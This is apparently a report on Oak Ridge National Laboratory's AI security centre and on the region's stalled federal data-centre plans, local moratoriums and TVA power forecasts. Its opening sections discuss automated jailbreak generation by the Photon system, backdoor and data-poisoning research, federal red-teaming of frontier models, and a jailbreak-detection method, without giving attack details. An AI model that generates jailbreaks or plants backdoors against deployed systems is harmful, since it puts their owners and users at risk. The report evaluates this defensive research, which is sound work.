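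Neither figure measures the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. At 60,000 prompts an hour, a success rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 60 jailbreaks and a rate of 10 per cent would produce 6,000. Even 6,000 might be variations on a single weakness, especially as Photon refines attacks that already work. The 95 per cent figure is an engineering achievement, because processors in a large parallel program often sit idle waiting for work, but they would be just as busy if every attack failed.

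A developer would want to know how many distinct weaknesses Photon found, how serious they were and whether they remained after a repair. ORNL's account does not name any model Photon tested, any weakness it found or any repair that followed. There also appears to be no public research paper on Photon. Only ORNL has provided evidence that Photon can run a great many tests, and there is no public evidence that it finds weaknesses other methods miss.

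### Does CAISER lead the nation?

ORNL calls CAISER "the nation's premier research center" for finding and reducing risks in AI systems, and says it leads the country in protecting them from attack. Its computing power is the strongest support for these claims, because few public research groups can test models on an exascale machine. The centre also has secure facilities and long-standing ties to security agencies.

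Its published research is a weaker basis for the claim, because other American institutions have done much of the field's central work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes and has updated a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists test teams from NIST, Johns Hopkins University, Carnegie Mellon University and Sandia National Laboratories, but none from ORNL. Anthropic took part in the study of 250 poisoned documents. Private firms also compete in testing. The disclosures in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describe Irregular, a company that attacks models for leading AI developers and governments to find the models' weaknesses.

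Begoli said in 2024 that nobody was looking at these problems in a truly systematic way, though in the same interview he put the number of papers on attacking AI at 340,000. CAISER is a serious research group with unusual equipment, but the public record does not establish that it leads the country.

The public record may leave out the center's best work. Sadovnik said that attacks developed on one model often work on others, so publishing one could put many systems at risk before their owners can repair them. A government agency may not want adversaries to know which model it uses or how that model fails. Companies that lend unreleased models for testing may also insist on confidentiality. These are good reasons to withhold attacks, but doing so prevents outsiders from judging whether the secret results are strong or weak. ORNL could publish the attacks' success rates before and after a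 repair, without naming the models or printing the prompts.

Defensive research is easier to share. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), produced with an ORNL researcher, describes a method for detecting jailbreak prompts from the scores a language model gives to possible next words. The project's public summary does not link it to CAISER.

### Federal testing of frontier models

ORNL belongs to Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a federal group that tests the most advanced AI models. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists ORNL among the group's ten DOE laboratories. Members jointly develop tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would to find its weaknesses. NIST's AI Safety Institute chaired the group at first. According to NIST's updated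 copy of the announcement, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and still leads TRAINS, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. CAISI is a separate organisation from CAISER.

TRAINS has since become more important. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government unreleased models, with few or no safeguards, for testing. Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. The government has not disclosed the details of the agreements or which tests TRAINS will use.

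The TRAINS announcement names only ORNL, and no public document shows that CAISER, or Photon, has tested a frontier model for the group. CAISER is still an obvious candidate to do the laboratory's share of this work, because Begoli said in 2024 that its main role in serving other agencies was to run red-teaming experiments.

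## Why were private AI data centres proposed at Oak Ridge, and why did the plan stall?

The Trump administration wanted companies to build AI data centres quickly, and DOE owned large sites that already had roads, water and power lines. In April 2025 the department identified 16 sites that might be suitable, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the DOE agency responsible for nuclear weapons (NNSA, 2026). On 24 July DOE picked four to offer to private developers: the Oak Ridge Reservation, Idaho National Laboratory, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and a former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky.

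The plan covered new power plants as well as data centres. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the projects would make the grid more reliable and reduce energy costs. Many people around Oak Ridge came to fear that the projects would make the grid less reliable and raise energy costs.

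SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) quotes a news report that officials were using federal land partly to overcome growing local opposition to data centres.

### The offer at Oak Ridge

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) asked for proposals on 30 September 2025 and gave companies two months to reply. Under the terms in DOE's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers* (2025), successful applicants could sign long leases but would have to build, run and eventually dismantle the data centres entirely at their own expense. They would also make their own agreements with the utility to connect to the grid. DOE would compare the proposals on their technology, finances and plans for getting permits.

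These terms put most of the financial risk on the companies, which in return would get a site close to a national laboratory. Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, called the offer "more than a ground lease" because a tenant might also become the laboratory's partner. The announcement did not describe what that partnership would involve.

DOE offered 95 acres west of ORNL, where Bethel Valley Road meets Highway 95, and 150 acres at the East Tennessee Technology Park, an industrial park on the site of K-25, a wartime uranium plant. Hellbender Press' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (2026) reports that 83 of the 150 acres belong to the Manhattan Project National Historical Park and that DOE's announcement did not mention this.

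Only five weeks earlier, a viewing platform had opened at K-25 so visitors could see the size of the demolished building, which covered 44 acres. Hellbender Press, an environmental news site, asked whether data centres were already "trumping our national history".

### Why DOE turned the proposals down

Ben Williams, a DOE spokesman at Oak Ridge, told Hellbender Press in August 2026 that companies had submitted proposals before the deadline but that DOE was turning them down for now. It would focus on completing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, a former enrichment site in Ohio. Williams said DOE had not yet decided whether Oak Ridge would host large data centres. The department does not appear to have reopened the offer since.

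The only reason Williams gave was that DOE was focusing its resources elsewhere, and he did not explain why it preferred the other two sites. He said all three had suitable land, water, transmission lines and transport, so these factors do not explain the choice. Portsmouth was not among the four sites DOE picked in July 2025, although the department said then that it might add others.

Progress at Paducah is probably part of the reason the plan stalled. In late July 2026, *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026) reported plans for a $100 billion development there. Officials may have wanted to finish a deal of that size before negotiating another.

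Other industries also compete for land at Oak Ridge. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State* (2026), published the same month as Williams's statement, promotes the area as the centre of a "nuclear renaissance". DOE has transferred more than 2,500 acres there for economic reuse, and businesses on that land have announced about $10 billion of investment. Some plan to enrich uranium, make reactor fuel or build very small reactors. DOE may have felt less need for data centres at Oak Ridge because of this investment, though it has not linked these projects to its decision.

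The evidence that local opposition stalled the plan is weak. Several councils and county commissions around Oak Ridge voted for pauses on data centres in June and July 2026, but Williams did not cite opposition. The pauses most likely did not cover the federal parcels, and the administration was using federal land partly to get around such resistance.

### A gigawatt compared with Frontier

ORNL already runs large computers, so another data centre might sound like more of the same. The project at Savannah River shows how much larger a private one can be. In July 2026 NNSA chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease there for a data centre of 1 gigawatt. Frontier drew 21.1 megawatts when it set its speed record in 2022:

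1,000 megawatts ÷ 21.1 megawatts ≈ 47.

At full power, the Savannah River centre would use 47 times as much electricity as Frontier, or about as much as 800,000 average American homes. The comparison with Frontier is rough, because the centre's one-gigawatt figure may include cooling and other equipment, while Frontier's covers only the computer during one demanding test.

DOE's announcement for Oak Ridge gave no power figure, and a centre there might have been much smaller. But even one a tenth of the size would have used nearly five times as much power as Frontier.

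Amentum's project would generate about 2 gigawatts of electricity on site, from natural gas at first and nuclear power later. NNSA says this would meet the centre's needs without shifting costs to existing electricity customers. The company has won only the right to negotiate, and any lease would still need permits, safety reviews and other federal approvals.

### The county and city moratoriums

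Oak Ridge lies in Anderson and Roane counties. Anderson County's zoning rules, adopted in 1977, did not mention data centres. If a company had applied to build one, the county's Board of Zoning Appeals would have had to make a judgement call, according to Anderson County (2026).

The county's planning commission drafted rules to fill the gap. A data centre would need at least eight acres in an industrial zone, and its owner would have to show in writing that the area had enough power, water and sewer capacity. The draft also limited noise and required a financial guarantee for cleaning up the site. Similar rules would have applied to cryptocurrency mines and large battery storage facilities.

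On 15 June 2026 residents filled the courthouse for a hearing on the draft. The county commission voted unanimously for a two-year moratorium on all three kinds of facility instead of passing the draft. Residents and commissioners had raised concerns about noise, water use and emergencies, according to The Courier News' *No data centers, crypto, batteries for two years* (2026). Commissioner Sabra Beauchamp asked how the grid would cope with data centres when the area had already had rolling blackouts at Christmas.

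Beauchamp was probably referring to December 2022, when extreme cold knocked out some of TVA's coal and gas plants and the utility ordered its first rolling power cuts. The shortage gave people good reason to ask whether the region had power to spare, although data centres did not cause it.

The county's law director, James Brooks, and its mayor, Terry Frank, did not believe the county could ban data centres permanently. The Courier News' *County slows traffic* (2026) reported that Brooks confirmed in July that the temporary halt was legal. He said the state had decided that counties could not be made to pay for the grid and water improvements that data centres require, but had left other questions open.

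Anderson County's moratorium mainly gives the county until June 2028 to write rules for data centres before anyone applies to build one. It has not blocked any known project. Nobody had applied to build a data centre on the land it covers before the vote or in the month after it. The commissioners could have adopted the planning commission's draft rules and tightened them later, but a developer who applied in the meantime might have had a right to build under the weaker version.

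In Roane County, commissioners voted on 13 July to ask the regional planning commission to pursue a moratorium on data centres. They extended the proposed length from 180 days to two years, and some of the audience applauded. WIVK's *Roane County Commission Seeks Two-Year Pause on Data Centers* (2026) quotes Commissioner Brad Goss, who has experience with fires, calling such buildings "a monster to deal with" in an emergency. Goss said the county already had trouble providing fire protection.

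That vote was a request, and the planning commission still had to work out how to establish a formal moratorium. Hellbender Press later wrote that two-year moratoriums were "going into effect" in both counties. There is no clear public record of a final vote in Roane, so its moratorium is less certain than Anderson's.

Other local governments chose shorter pauses. Clinton, the seat of Anderson County, approved a six-month pause on 22 June. Its zoning rules did not define a data centre, according to The Courier News' *Clinton approves six-month hold on data centers*, and the city manager wanted to be sure any new rules respected developers' legal rights. Loudon County, south of Oak Ridge, also voted for a six-month pause, according to WIVK's *Loudon County Approves Six-Month Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026).

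At the mayor's request, Knoxville's council agreed on 7 July to a one-year moratorium on large data centres (City of Knoxville, *City Council Approves North Waterfront Plan, Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). In June, the commission of surrounding Knox County had passed a separate resolution for a pause until 30 June 2027, or until it adopts new rules. In late July, Portier asked the planning commission to recommend whether the county should approve the pause (*Knox County Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

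### Whose rules apply in Oak Ridge?

None of these decisions binds the city of Oak Ridge. Anderson County's moratorium covers only unincorporated land, which is land outside city limits. Oak Ridge, like Clinton, has its own planning and zoning ordinances, and a company building on private land in the city would have to follow them. The city does not appear to have adopted a moratorium or special rules for data centres.

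The city has dealt with a private proposal before. In June 2020, Huotari (2020) reported in *Data center could be built on Summit, tax incentive to be considered* that GIGA Data Centers of Atlanta wanted to use a building of about 30,000 square feet on Pine Ridge that had once stored documents for a nuclear weapons plant. The discussion then was about a tax incentive rather than a ban.

Most of the Oak Ridge Reservation is inside the city limits, so the county moratoriums would probably not apply to the land DOE offered even if it were private. The land is also federally owned, and under the US Constitution a city or county generally cannot regulate the federal government's own activities unless Congress allows it. For example, DOE did not need Oak Ridge's zoning approval to install Frontier.

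A private company that leases federal land is in a less certain position because it is not part of the government. In 1987 the US Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a private company mining in a national forest. But the court assumed, without deciding, that federal law prevented the state from controlling how the land was used. A data centre company at Oak Ridge could therefore argue that zoning did not apply to it, but it would find it harder to avoid rules on noise or pollution.

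DOE's announcement required applicants to plan for "regulatory and permitting requirements" but did not say whether these included local zoning. DOE could choose to write local standards into a lease, and in July 2025 it had promised to consult local governments and tribes about the projects.

The city would have much more control if DOE gave up ownership of the land. Once federal land passes to a local body or a company, the constitutional protection for federal property no longer covers it, and ordinary zoning applies. DOE has already transferred thousands of acres at Oak Ridge and expects to transfer hundreds more soon. A future data centre on that land would probably need the city's approval, while one on nearby land leased from DOE might not.

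### TVA's forecasts and the risk to customers

TVA includes data centres in its forecasts of how much electricity the region will need. It uses those forecasts to decide which power plants to build and recovers the cost through electricity bills, so the forecasts matter even to people who will never live near a data centre.

The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy (SACE), an environmental group based in Knoxville, considers many of the forecasts too speculative. It argues that TVA is turning back to fossil fuels to meet demand that may never appear, and that this harms both its customers and the environment. SACE has also called for an 18-month national moratorium on data centres so that governments can first set rules on pollution, costs and transparency.

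This demand is hard to forecast because a developer may ask several utilities for power before choosing a site. If each utility counts the request, one data centre appears in several forecasts. Plans can also change quickly. Companies were competing to build at Oak Ridge in December 2025, but by August 2026 DOE was turning them all down.

A power plant costs money even when nobody needs its output. Suppose a new plant costs $100 million a year to own, and TVA expects data centres to cover $80 million of that. If only half of those data centres open, they would pay $40 million, and other customers' share would rise from $20 million to $60 million, because TVA has no shareholders to absorb the loss.

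Building too little is also risky. A large power plant usually takes longer to build than a data centre, so a utility that waits until every customer has signed a contract may run short. Shortages can lead to power cuts, as happened in 2022. This is a good reason to build some extra capacity, but it does not show that TVA's forecasts are right or that gas plants are the best way to meet the forecast demand.

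TVA could protect other customers by charging data centres separately. Elk Valley Times' *Commission votes to not allow data centers in county* cites regional reports that TVA wrote to 153 power companies in February to begin creating a separate class of rates for data centres that use a lot of power. These rates could make data centres pay for the plants and lines they need. They would do less about SACE's main worry, because a data centre that never opened would not pay them. To address that, TVA would also have to require deposits or minimum payments before it started building.

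Under the Savannah River plan, the developer would instead supply power from a plant on the site. If the data centre failed, the developer and its lenders could bear most of the loss. That addresses much of the objection about bills, but SACE's objection to fossil fuels would remain because the plant would run on natural gas at first.

### The reactor at Clinch River

TVA is also planning a small modular reactor at its Clinch River site in Oak Ridge. Small modular reactors produce less power than conventional ones, and their designers hope to save money by making many of the parts in factories. In May 2025, TVA applied for a permit to build a BWRX-300, a design that produces about 300 megawatts. DOE is paying part of the cost, and TVA was still pursuing the project in September 2026, according to Hellbender Press.

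Supporters of nuclear power often present reactors like the BWRX-300 as a way to supply data centres. One BWRX-300 could power about 14 supercomputers like Frontier, but a 1-gigawatt data centre would need more than three of the reactors. TVA hopes to have its first one running in the early 2030s, which could help the region with later growth but is too late for data centres that open in the next few years.

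Even if the data centres never come, a reactor can supply homes and factories, and TVA could use it to replace older plants. But if a first-of-its-kind reactor costs more than expected, customers could end up paying for it through their bills. Forecasts of data centre demand make that risk easier to justify.

### ORNL's research on data centres

In February 2026 ORNL announced the Next-Generation Data Centers Institute, where specialists in materials, cybersecurity and computing will study problems such as data centres' energy efficiency and cooling. Streiffer, the laboratory's director, said AI data centres' electricity needs could double or triple within about ten years and would strain "infrastructure that is already under pressure".

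Planning for this growth is hard because Streiffer's range is wide. Utilities must add as much supply for AI data centres as those centres use today if demand doubles, and twice as much if it triples.

Better cooling could save a lot of power at this scale. Engineers measure the overhead with a ratio called power usage effectiveness:

PUE = electricity used by the whole site ÷ electricity used by the computers.

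A site with a PUE of 1.3 uses 30 per cent more electricity than its computers do, mostly for cooling. If its computers draw 1 gigawatt, lowering the PUE to 1.1 saves 200 megawatts, more than nine times what Frontier drew in its record run. ORNL gained useful experience in reducing this overhead by cooling Frontier with warm water.

Greater efficiency may not reduce total electricity use, however. Frontier is more efficient than Summit was but uses more power, and private companies could use any electricity savings to run more chips on the same grid connection. The institute's work could help each data centre do more computing with the same electricity, but local governments and utilities would still have to decide how many the region can support.
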